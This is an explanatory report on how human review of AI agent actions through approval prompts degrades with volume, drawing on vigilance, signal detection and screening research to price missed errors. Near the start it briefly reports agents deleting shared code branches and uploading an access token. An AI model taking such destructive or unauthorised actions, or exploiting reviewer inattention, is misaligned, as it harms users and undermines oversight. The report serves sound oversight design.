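# How human review of AI actions loses accuracy as volume rises, and how to price the loss

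## Why minutes understate the cost of human review

Human review of AI actions is a safeguard in which a person decides whether an AI system may carry out a step it has proposed. The reviewer usually sees an approval prompt, an on-screen request to allow or block one action. These prompts have spread with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Companies usually count the cost of review as the reviewer's time. Research on sustained watching, hospital alarms and drug warnings suggests that lost accuracy is a further cost, since people who must judge many items may catch fewer of the ones that matter.

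Coding agents show the problem. A developer gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent waits for the developer to press "allow" before it runs many of its commands. Anthropic, which makes one such agent, says in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Most of the commands are harmless, but some are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents including one in which an agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

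Suppose a developer who costs the employer $90 an hour answers 200 prompts a day at eight seconds each. That takes about 27 minutes and costs $40 a day, or $10,000 over 250 working days. Eight seconds is realistic for at least one group. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or blocked every action of a simulated assistant. They took an average of 142 seconds for 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

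Suppose that one action in 1,000 is bad, so the developer reviews 50 bad actions in the year. If they stop 80% of them, ten go through. If months of clicking lower that rate to 60%, twenty go through. The review costs $10,000 in wages either way, or less in the second case if the developer has also started to click faster.

### Budgets with no line for misses

Published cost models have the same gap. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) estimates the cost of software projects in which agents do much of the work. It calculates the cost of review by multiplying the number of checkpoints by the average review time and the reviewer's hourly cost. At the strictest of its four levels of oversight, every agent action is a checkpoint. Another term covers the hours people spend reworking outputs the reviewer rejected, but the human-review formula has no term for bad outputs the reviewer approved. The possible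 harm from an undetected error helps determine how many checkpoints a task gets, but the formula doesn't count it as a cost.

A reviewer who tires and rejects less therefore makes the project look cheaper in two ways, because the reviews get shorter and there is less rework to pay for. El-Ramly set out to forecast development spending and has not yet tested the model on real projects, so the omission is understandable, but it matters when someone uses the same calculation to price review as a safeguard.

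*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of AI models on professional tasks, similarly prices review as an expert's time at the median wage, which averages 109 minutes, or $86, per task. One of its formulas for savings divides the combined cost of an attempt and its review by the share of attempts in which the model's work beats a human's. In effect, the person keeps running the model until it produces good work, so the formula holds only if the reviewer can always recognise good work.

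In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calls measuring review only by time the stopwatch view. He contrasts it with a ledger view, in which the minutes saved are weighed against the errors missed. He imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. On the stopwatch view, the second analyst did better, despite missing both errors.

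Lijo also gives a simple model of why shorter reviews can miss more errors. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, a reviewer finds 86% of errors in ten minutes and 63% in five, so halving the time raises the share missed from 14% to 37%. The curve is an assumption borrowed from search theory, and it describes haste, not fatigue, but a budget in minutes would record either one as a saving.

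### What to count

Four quantities describe a reviewer's work:

- **Catch rate:** the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops. Psychologists call it the hit rate.
- **False-block rate:** the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops, or the false-alarm rate in psychology.
- **Base rate:** the share of all reviewed items that are in fact bad.
- **Review load:** the number of items one reviewer handles in a session or shift.

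The review load in Yan's experiment was 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond the task the user had set, a base rate of 39%. Participants blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the eleven that the task required 94.1% of the time, a false-block rate of 5.9%. Yan chose the base rate, which is far higher than the one in 1,000 in the developer's year above.

A catch rate depends on the bad action as well as the reviewer. In the same session, 30 of Yan's 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, a catch rate of 12%, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, a catch rate of 79%.

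The catch rate also depends on what counts as a bad action. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task, though some participants may have welcomed the phone call. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were simulated, but a catch rate for human reviewers also means little unless the standard for a bad action is fixed first.

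Approval rates are easier to collect but much less informative. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. A faultless reviewer would produce that figure if 3% of the actions were bad, but so would a person who blocks 3% of prompts at random and therefore catches 3% of the bad actions.

### Four meanings of "volume"

The claim that reviewers get worse as volume rises can refer to any of four changes, and the evidence on each comes from different sources.

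| What rises | A case in which it alone changes | Where most of the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | The same 40 prompts, over four hours instead of one | Laboratory watching tasks |
| Number of items (review load) | 200 prompts in an hour instead of 40, with the same share of bad actions | Alerts in prescribing software; AI approval prompts |
| Rarity of bad items | One bad action in 1,000 instead of one in 20, among the same number of prompts | Visual search experiments; professional screening |
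| Share of needless requests | Prompts for trivial file reads instead of deployments the developer wanted to see, with as many bad actions as before | Hospital alarms; alerts in prescribing software |

A prompt can be worth having even when bad actions are rare. A developer may want to be asked about every change to a live database, even if they all turn out to be fine.

In a real working day all four tend to rise together. Turan compares a guard (the program that decides which actions need a person) that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and argues that the busier guard can be less safe because, by the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking yes. That argument involves the number of reviews, the time spent on them and needless escalations, but the simulation behind it models only the number. Turan's simulated reviewer is perfectly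 reliable up to a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further item, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a bad action at the fiftieth item and a 20% chance from the sixty-fifth onwards. Turan acknowledges that the shape of this curve is assumed. The simulation shows what would follow if load alone wore people down, and experiments on long watches or needless alarms cannot supply the missing numbers.

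Measurements on people can also conflate the meanings. In a study of its own product, Anthropic found that paid testers stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has judged more items, usually worked longer and seen more harmless requests, so we can't tell from the two percentages which of these caused the drop.

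Unlike the other factors, the rarity of errors may justify a lower catch rate. In Lijo's model, the best amount of checking shrinks as errors become rarer, and below some error rate it is zero because the expected loss is too small to justify the time. But a reviewer who underestimates the error rate works too quickly and misses more errors.

### Discriminability and the response criterion

A catch rate can fall for different reasons, which need different fixes. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, distinguishes two of them. Each proposed action seems dangerous to the reviewer to some degree. Bad actions usually seem more dangerous than good ones, but the two ranges overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from good and bad actions follow bell curves of the same width.

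Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It expresses how well a person can tell bad items from good ones, whatever their readiness to say "bad". The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before saying "bad": the point on the scale above which they press "block". If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then

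d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate).

The criterion, measured upwards from the average good action, is −z(false-block rate). (Many textbooks measure it from the midpoint between the curves instead, which gives different numbers.)

A developer might start out catching 80% of bad actions and wrongly blocking 5% of good ones, then some hours later catch only 60% of bad actions. To interpret that drop, we also need to know the developer's later rate of false blocks.

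| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-block rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 1.64 |
| Later, readier to approve | 60% | 1.3% | 2.48 | 2.23 |
| Later, less able to tell | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 1.64 |

The developer who has become more willing to approve can still tell good actions from bad ones as well as before, but now needs more evidence to block one. A clearer prompt would not fix that. Removing harmless prompts might, because "block" would then be the right answer more often. Test items might also help by reminding the reviewer that bad actions do occur.

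If a developer has become less able to tell good actions from bad, asking for more caution leads to many more wrong blocks. At a d′ of 1.90, getting back to an 80% catch rate means wrongly blocking nearly 15% of good actions, about 29 a day out of 200 instead of 10. Better remedies are rest, if tiredness is the cause, or better information. The information can be improved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research proposals and products, finds that most prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?" with no context. Anyone answering that question is guessing, so their d′ is zero and they block good actions at the same rate as bad ones.

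Reviewers may be unable to judge a command even when they can read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Showing reviewers more text does not reliably help either. In the studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in a long display of the agent's steps.

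Reviewers also approve actions without reading them, which neither bell curve describes. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, so general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

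Unread prompts lower the measured d′ even when the reviewer's skill hasn't changed. Suppose the fresh developer in the table reads three in four prompts as skillfully as before and approves the rest without reading them. The catch rate drops to 60% and the false-block rate to 3.75%, which gives a d′ of 2.03. On the prompts the developer reads, d′ is still 2.49, so the drop comes from skipped prompts rather than a weaker ability to tell good from bad. The remedy here is to show fewer prompts or give the developer some reason to stop at each one. Someone who measures d′ should therefore also record how long reviewers spend on each prompt, since answers that come too fast for reading show which prompts were skipped.

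### What an alert is worth

Detectors and alarms, like people, have catch rates and false-block rates. Both rates can look excellent while almost every alert is wrong, because the share of alerts that point to a real hazard, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often real hazards occur.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, and one action in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts, or about 1.9%, are correct. A person who learns from experience to dismiss these alerts will be right about 98 times in 100.

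When bad actions are rare, the false-block rate matters most. Anthropic built a two-stage automated check to stand in for the human approver. The fast first stage alone blocks 8.5% of good actions and misses 6.6% of bad ones. Adding a slower stage that re-examines the flagged actions cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The miss rates rest on only 52 real bad actions. If one action in 1,000 is bad, about 1% of the first stage's alerts are correct, compared with about 17% for the two stages together. Despite the extra misses, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the slower stage improves discrimination as well as shifting the criterion.

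An approval prompt is a kind of alert, so the base rate a reviewer faces is the positive predictive value of whatever rule or program decides which actions need approval. With the detector that catches 95% of bad actions and flags 5% of good ones, a developer sees about 51 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000, and one prompt in 54 is bad instead of one in 1,000. But the developer never sees the other 5% of bad actions.

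Someone who has to put a price on human review can start with the existing evidence, which shows which kinds of volume make reviewers catch fewer bad actions, and by roughly how much. The next step is to measure the particular team's catch rate, because it varies with the prompts they see and the bad actions they face. The price can then be calculated from those measurements, the base rate of bad actions, and the loss from one missed action. The last step is to choose between a filter, a better prompt, a second reviewer and no review at all, based on how much of that price each would remove.

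## What laboratory vigilance experiments show about time on task

Psychologists have measured the effect of time on watch since the 1940s. Their best-known finding, the vigilance decrement, is that people watching continuously for an occasional signal detect fewer signals, or detect them more slowly, as the session goes on. The research began with British airborne radar observers who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines in the Second World War. They missed more of the faint blips on their screens the longer they watched, even though they had extensive training and strong reasons to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

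### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simplified version of the radar task. Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014) describes the display as a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches around the edge once every second. Occasionally the pointer moved 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key. The task lasted two hours.

The double jumps were rare, but accounts differ on the rate. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives 12 in 20 minutes, or one step in 100. Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a computer version modelled on the original, has 12 in 30 minutes, or one step in 150. PsyToolkit, a library of psychology experiments, gives a share of just over half a percent, which is closer to the lower rate.

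Detections fell by about 10% between the first half-hour and the second, then declined only gradually over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press chapter.

Mackworth tried several variations, which Shalev summarises. When participants took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, their performance recovered fully. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone while they watched, did worse overall but improved sharply when a call after an hour urged them to try harder. A third group was told to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft would enter a danger zone, but the warning made no difference.

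The telephone result suggests that people could still see many of the jumps they had been missing. It doesn't show why detection recovered, because the call encouraged the participants, interrupted a dull task, and ended the distraction of waiting for the call.

### What makes the decline steeper

Mackworth's pointer moved 60 times a minute, and the participant had to check and dismiss almost every step. The event rate is the rate at which all items arrive, signals and non-signals together. According to the National Academies Press chapter, people detect fewer signals when the event rate is higher, and their performance usually declines more over the session. A faster rate still worsened performance when experimenters added signals in proportion. When only non-signals are added, signals also become a smaller share of the total, which could explain part of the effect.

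Parasuraman (1979) argued that people lose the ability to tell signals from non-signals only when events come quickly and the task also loads memory. He distinguished two kinds of task. In a successive task, the person compares each item with a remembered standard, as when listening for a tone slightly louder than usual. In a simultaneous task, everything the person needs for the judgment is present at once, as when listening for a tone inside a burst of noise.

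*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment by Parasuraman in which participants listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. About one sound in 15 was a target at either speed. Detections and false alarms both fell over the session in all four combinations of speed and task, but discriminability (d′) fell only in the fast successive task. In the other three, participants could still tell targets from other sounds as well as before but grew more reluctant to report them.

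An approval prompt that shows only the command resembles a successive task, since the reviewer has to remember what the user asked for. One that shows the user's instruction beside the command is closer to a simultaneous task. But a reviewer who spends eight seconds on each prompt sees fewer than eight a minute, and in Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies, discriminability fell only at about 24 events a minute or more.

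A later meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) found such losses in many more situations. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in discriminability from the first period of the session to the last by the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. A few very large values, including one of about 5, pulled the average up.

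The meta-analysis also separated sensory signals, such as a brighter flash, from cognitive ones, such as a particular digit. Event rate mattered very differently across the combinations:

| Task | Signals | Predicted effect as events go from 5 to 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | Sensory | Rises from near zero to about 1.0 |
| Simultaneous | Cognitive | Rises from near zero to about 0.5 |
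| Successive | Cognitive | Falls modestly |
| Simultaneous | Sensory | Falls modestly |

Checking commands against a remembered instruction would fall in the third row, where speed did not make the loss worse. This is weak reassurance, because the tasks in that row used digits, which are much simpler than shell commands.

These effect sizes can't be converted into a share of bad items missed. They are measured relative to the variation within each experiment, so the same drop in discriminability produces a larger effect size in a study with less variation. They also exclude detections lost only because people became more reluctant to respond.

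Detection also depends on how long the signal lasts. The National Academies Press chapter reports that detection improves as signals get longer, up to about four seconds. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when a signal stays in view. Mackworth's participants could no longer see a double jump once the pointer moved on. An approval prompt waits for an answer, so a reviewer whose mind wanders for ten seconds can still come back and read it, but the risk is that they click while still distracted.

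### Four explanations of the decline

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews (2008) argue that performance declines because monitoring is hard mental work that draws on a limited supply of attention, and a continuous task gives people no time to replenish it. This reversed an older belief that monitoring was easy and that people did it badly because it didn't stimulate them enough.

Ian Robertson and colleagues held a view closer to the older one. In the test they introduced in 1997, digits appear one after another and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The pressing becomes routine, and people press for the 3 as well, much as a reviewer might click "allow" out of habit. On this account, which psychologists call mindlessness, monotony leads people to stop attending to what they are doing.

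A third theory, from David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek (2015), is that people have as much attention late in a session as at the start, but get worse at keeping it on the task. More of it goes to mind-wandering, which is where attention drifts by default. Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues (2021) use this theory to interpret their results in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*.

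Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) explain the decline by opportunity cost. Watching a clock takes up mental capacity that could be used for something else, such as planning the evening. They propose that the feeling of effort reflects the value of the best alternative. On this account, people drift away from a task when something else starts to seem more worthwhile, even if they can still do the task.

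The theories suggest different results for breaks, pay and harder tasks. Because the theories are loosely specified, some of the entries below are inferences from them rather than predictions the theorists published.

| Explanation | Breaks | Pay | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Rest helps; switching to similar mental work helps less | Buys extra effort for a while, but the decline continues | Steeper decline |
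| Mindlessness | Any interruption of the routine helps | Helps if it makes people attend to each item | Shallower decline if the task becomes more engaging |
| Failing control of attention | Help if people return with the task back in mind | Slows the decline by giving people a reason to stay focused | Steeper decline, because the task has no attention to spare |
| Opportunity cost | Help if the alternatives have lost some of their appeal afterwards | Slows the decline by making the task more worthwhile | Steeper decline if the task uses capacity that people want for something else |

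Grier and colleagues (2003) tested whether mindlessness or depletion better explains the decline by comparing a conventional vigilance task with a version of Robertson's test, designed to make responding routine. Performance declined in both, and participants found the two equally demanding and stressful. That counts against the idea that people do these tasks mindlessly and without effort. It doesn't establish depletion, because repeatedly returning your attention to a dull task is also tiring, and the opportunity-cost theory predicts a feeling of effort too. Bedi and colleagues (2024) argued that the digits in Robertson's test are too easy to tell apart for it to be a good measure of sustained attention, and that the errors come from people being too ready to respond.

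Experiments that vary the timing of items provide some evidence for the effort theories. When items arrive at regular intervals, people can relax briefly between them. Irregular timing removes those rests, and the National Academies Press chapter reports that it makes performance worse. If monotony were the main problem, less predictable timing should have helped.

Short breaks are harder to interpret. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. Half a minute seems very little time to restore an exhausted supply of attention, though perhaps breaks every five minutes keep it from running out. An experiment comparing complete rest with a different demanding task, during breaks of equal length, would better distinguish the theories.

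Experiments with harder tasks have had mixed results. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signals. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. Tasks can be made harder in several ways, and an extra display may add interest as well as work. Practice also affects whether performance declines. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until part of the task became automatic, and performance on that part then held steady.

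An experiment with pay could test whether performance declines because of depletion or opportunity cost. If a large bonus announced late in a session restored performance and kept it up, the supply of attention could hardly have run out. Mackworth's telephone call came close to this experiment, but it offered encouragement instead of money. Pay also changes how willing people are to report a signal. According to See, detections rise when the rewards favour reporting, so an experiment on pay has to count false alarms as well.

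None of the four theories explains all of these results. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion the most popular explanation, but vague and qualitative at best. The 2025 review of the field concludes that several causes probably act together, in proportions that vary with the task. For someone pricing review, a remedy suggested by one theory therefore needs a trial on the actual work.

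### Lost ability or a stricter criterion

Researchers also disagree about whether detections fall because people lose discriminability or because their response criterion becomes stricter. The disagreement began when the field adopted signal detection theory. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious over a session while d′, the measure of discriminability, stayed the same. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. The two studies' tasks differed in many ways, including how often people had to respond. John Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently became stricter, which often explained the whole fall in detections. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. The 1995 meta-analysis then shifted opinion towards lost discriminability.

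One reason people might become stricter is that they learn how rare the signals are. Experimenters often give a short practice session with many signals, so participants begin by expecting too many. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. People reported signals too often at first, then reported fewer, moving closer to the true rate. This adjustment is reasonable and can happen without fatigue, but it still leads to more misses.

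In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many apparent losses of discriminability come from the way researchers calculate it. A stricter criterion should reduce detections and false alarms together. But when a task is short and easy, people make almost no false alarms, so only detections can fall much, and the calculation can show a loss of discriminability when only the criterion has changed.

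Suppose a person's true d′ is 4 throughout a session. At first they detect 84% of targets and raise a false alarm on 0.13% of non-targets. Later they require more evidence before reporting a target, so they detect 60% and raise a false alarm on 0.01%. If each period has 200 non-targets, the person will probably make no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ has no finite value when a rate is zero, so researchers often substitute half a false alarm, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% for both periods. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.1, although the person can tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

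Thomson and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched for words naming four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. Discriminability seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers analysed all the responses together. When they compared only the targets with the similar animals, the criterion still became stricter but discriminability no longer fell.

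Fraulini and colleagues disputed the Thomson group's theory and methods in 2017, and the 2025 review agrees with them that the group ignored much of the earlier literature. The Thomson group's argument applies best to brief, easy tasks. It does not refute experiments like Jane Mackworth's, in which people made enough false alarms to measure.

Some substitutes for d′, such as A′, have a similar problem. A′ runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. In simulations by McCarley and colleagues, A′ fell whenever people became more biased in either direction, even though their true ability stayed the same. That casts doubt on small reported declines, such as one from about 0.91 to 0.89 in a study by the researchers who wrote the 2025 review.

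### Separating lapses from judgment

Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett pointed out in 1963 that people may stop attending to the display for a while. In a standard analysis, these lapses can look like a stricter criterion, lower discriminability or both, as with the developer who skipped a quarter of the prompts.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated these possibilities by varying the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve shows how often a person reports a signal at each strength. A common form is

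P(report) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × Φ((x − μ) / σ),

where x is the strength of the signal and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. Each of the other terms stands for a different way of failing:

- **μ** is the midpoint of the curve. It moves up when a person becomes stricter.
- **σ** describes how gradually the curve rises. It grows when a person becomes worse at telling strong signals from weak ones.
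- **λ** is the lapse rate, the share of even unmistakable signals that the person fails to report.
- **γ** is the guess rate, the share of items reported when there is no evidence of a signal.

A person with a lapse rate of 10% reports at most 90% of signals, however obvious they are. An experiment that uses only subtle signals can't show this limit, because people miss many of those even when they don't lapse.

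McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults. By the last block, participants were stricter about reporting a signal, somewhat worse at telling signals from non-signals, and more prone to lapses of attention. Other researchers had proposed all three changes.

Later work supports the lapses and the stricter criterion better than the loss of discriminability. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online. They found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence for lost discriminability, which means the data barely favoured one answer over the other. Gyles and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, also used an online task,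 possibly the same one, so the two papers may not be independent.

Román-Caballero and colleagues, in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people. An earlier analysis of data from the same test had found a clear decline in A′. With the curves, lapses better explained the apparent loss of discriminability. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports changes in criterion, lapses and guesses, but not in discriminability, when people judged the distance between two small marks.

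Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also found that people became stricter without losing discriminability. Their result is the newest, but it comes from a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, which gives less detail than a full paper. The 2025 review of the field is a historical account and does not pool these studies into a new estimate.

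For approval prompts, lapses are the most worrying of these changes, because a reviewer who has stopped reading may approve anything. A reviewer who has only become more reluctant to block commands still blocks the most alarming ones. If reviewers miss obvious planted errors late in a session, the cause is more likely inattention than the difficulty of the judgments.

### The size and timing of the decline

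Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, looked for a typical curve of detection over time in 37 studies of simple visual signals. The combined results showed almost no relation between time and detection, because experiments differed too much in how well people did at the start. When he grouped the studies by starting level, he found that detection fell by an average of about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

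Detection rates fell by more than 10 percentage points in about half of the studies. Rates that began above 90% levelled off at around 70%, while those that began between 30% and 39% showed no decline. Teichner calculated his average by assuming that all the groups followed a curve of the same shape.

Few studies had measured starting levels properly, so he also had to estimate them, using the highest score from the first 30 minutes. The highest of several scores is partly luck, so later scores would tend to be lower even if nobody's attention changed. But many studies reported results only every 20 or 30 minutes, which would hide a steep early fall. The true average could be somewhat smaller or larger than 10 points.

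The size of the loss varied widely between experiments. The 2025 review reproduces curves from three early laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. The detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from roughly 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Tasks that involved following a moving pointer tended to produce larger losses, and Teichner suspected that eye fatigue was the cause. In experiments with a sweeping clock hand that occasionally paused, people detected pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds fairly well but missed far more of the shorter ones as time went on.

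The decline can also start much sooner than in Mackworth's study, sometimes within five minutes, as McCarley and Yamani note in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*. In an experiment that compared people with jumping spiders, people detected about 80% of targets at first and about 70% by the third of three roughly four-minute periods. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a clear decline among 56 people even when targets were not extremely rare, making up 10%, 15% or 20% of the images.

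Nobody can yet use these results to calculate the decline for a job from its features. *Developing a Predictive Model for Vigilance Performance* calls the lack of such predictions a critical gap. In approval work, prompts stay on the screen and people answer them at their own pace, both of which should help. But judging a command takes more thought than spotting a double jump, and results from tasks that use symbols have been less consistent than those from sensory tasks. Until a team has its own measurements, a decline of 10 points is reasonable to try in a calculation, along with zero and 20.

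Those measurements depend on when in a session they are taken. Suppose a reviewer's catch rate starts at 80% and falls towards 70%, with the gap to 70% halving every 15 minutes. The reviewer catches an average of 78% of bad actions over the first ten minutes, but 71% over an unbroken four-hour session. A ten-minute test at the start of the day would therefore underestimate the session's misses by about a quarter.

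## Rare errors and professional screeners

A reviewer can miss bad actions simply because there are so few of them. People searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people searched images and reported whether each contained a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports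 that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets are present in 10% or fewer of searches.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in a screening task, the image stays until the screener chooses to leave it. These experiments therefore resemble approval work more closely than Mackworth's clock did. They also imply that a reviewer will catch a larger share of bad actions in a test full of them than at work. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were bad, and people who caught 60% of those might catch a far smaller share if only one action in 1,000 were bad.

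### Why people miss rare targets

When targets become rare, people detect fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms, and they answer "nothing here" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This is partly because they adopt a stricter response criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

A stricter criterion causes more misses but fewer false alarms. Suppose that searchers who miss 7% of targets raise a false alarm on 3% of empty bags. If d′ stays the same and they become strict enough to miss 30%, their false-alarm rate drops to about 0.23%. Among 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain targets, they now miss 23 more targets and stop 274 fewer harmless bags. That is a good trade only if a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, so it is a bad trade when the target is a bomb.

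Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies show that they look at fewer objects in each image, so they miss some targets without ever looking at them. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss.

*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes a model from Wolfe's group that combines the stricter criterion with the shorter search. In this model, the searcher picks out an object, compares it with a threshold for reporting, and keeps looking until further search no longer seems worthwhile. A run of empty images raises the threshold and shortens the search. In one baggage-screening experiment, untrained people missed more targets as the session went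 on when targets were rare (a 2% base rate), but not when they were common. That fits Craig's view that people on a long watch grow stricter as they learn how rare signals are.

Other misses may occur because a person who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times presses it again before the target has registered. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, this habit explains the effect in some circumstances. Haste doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because Wolfe and colleagues found that slowing people down did not improve the detection of rare targets. Pairing searchers and mixing in more common targets didn't help either. The one method that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. False alarms rose too, as they would if the bursts had relaxed the criterion. But the bursts would also have broken a habit of pressing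 "absent", so we can't tell which of the two changes improved detection.

Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets earned different rewards than when all targets earned the same reward. When reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later found it in trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration, and Evans and colleagues found it in trained radiologists. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites both results. However, another study of radiologists, using chest X-rays, found no effect when the base rate varied between 2% and 28%.

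Covert tests at airports have found high miss rates, over 70% in one operation. These tests are poor evidence of how rarity affects detection, because they don't show how many of the same weapons the screeners would have caught if weapons had been common.

### Breast screening in England

The English breast screening programme provides the largest test of whether the laboratory decline appears in skilled work with real stakes. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers must be accredited, read at least 5,000 cases a year and audit their own results.

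The two readers work through the cases in batches, normally in the same order. If their attention fades during a batch, both will be least attentive on the same women's cases. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the second reader starts from the other end of the batch. A computer randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. In some of the same-order batches, both readers went backwards, so that reading in reverse didn't reveal which group a batch belonged to.

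The trial ran for a year at 46 centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. The median batch had 35 cases. Reversing the order made no detectable difference:

| Outcome | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a detected cancer | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Records from eight centres had led the researchers to expect one extra cancer to be detected for every 2,000 women, an increase of 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes a benefit of that size.

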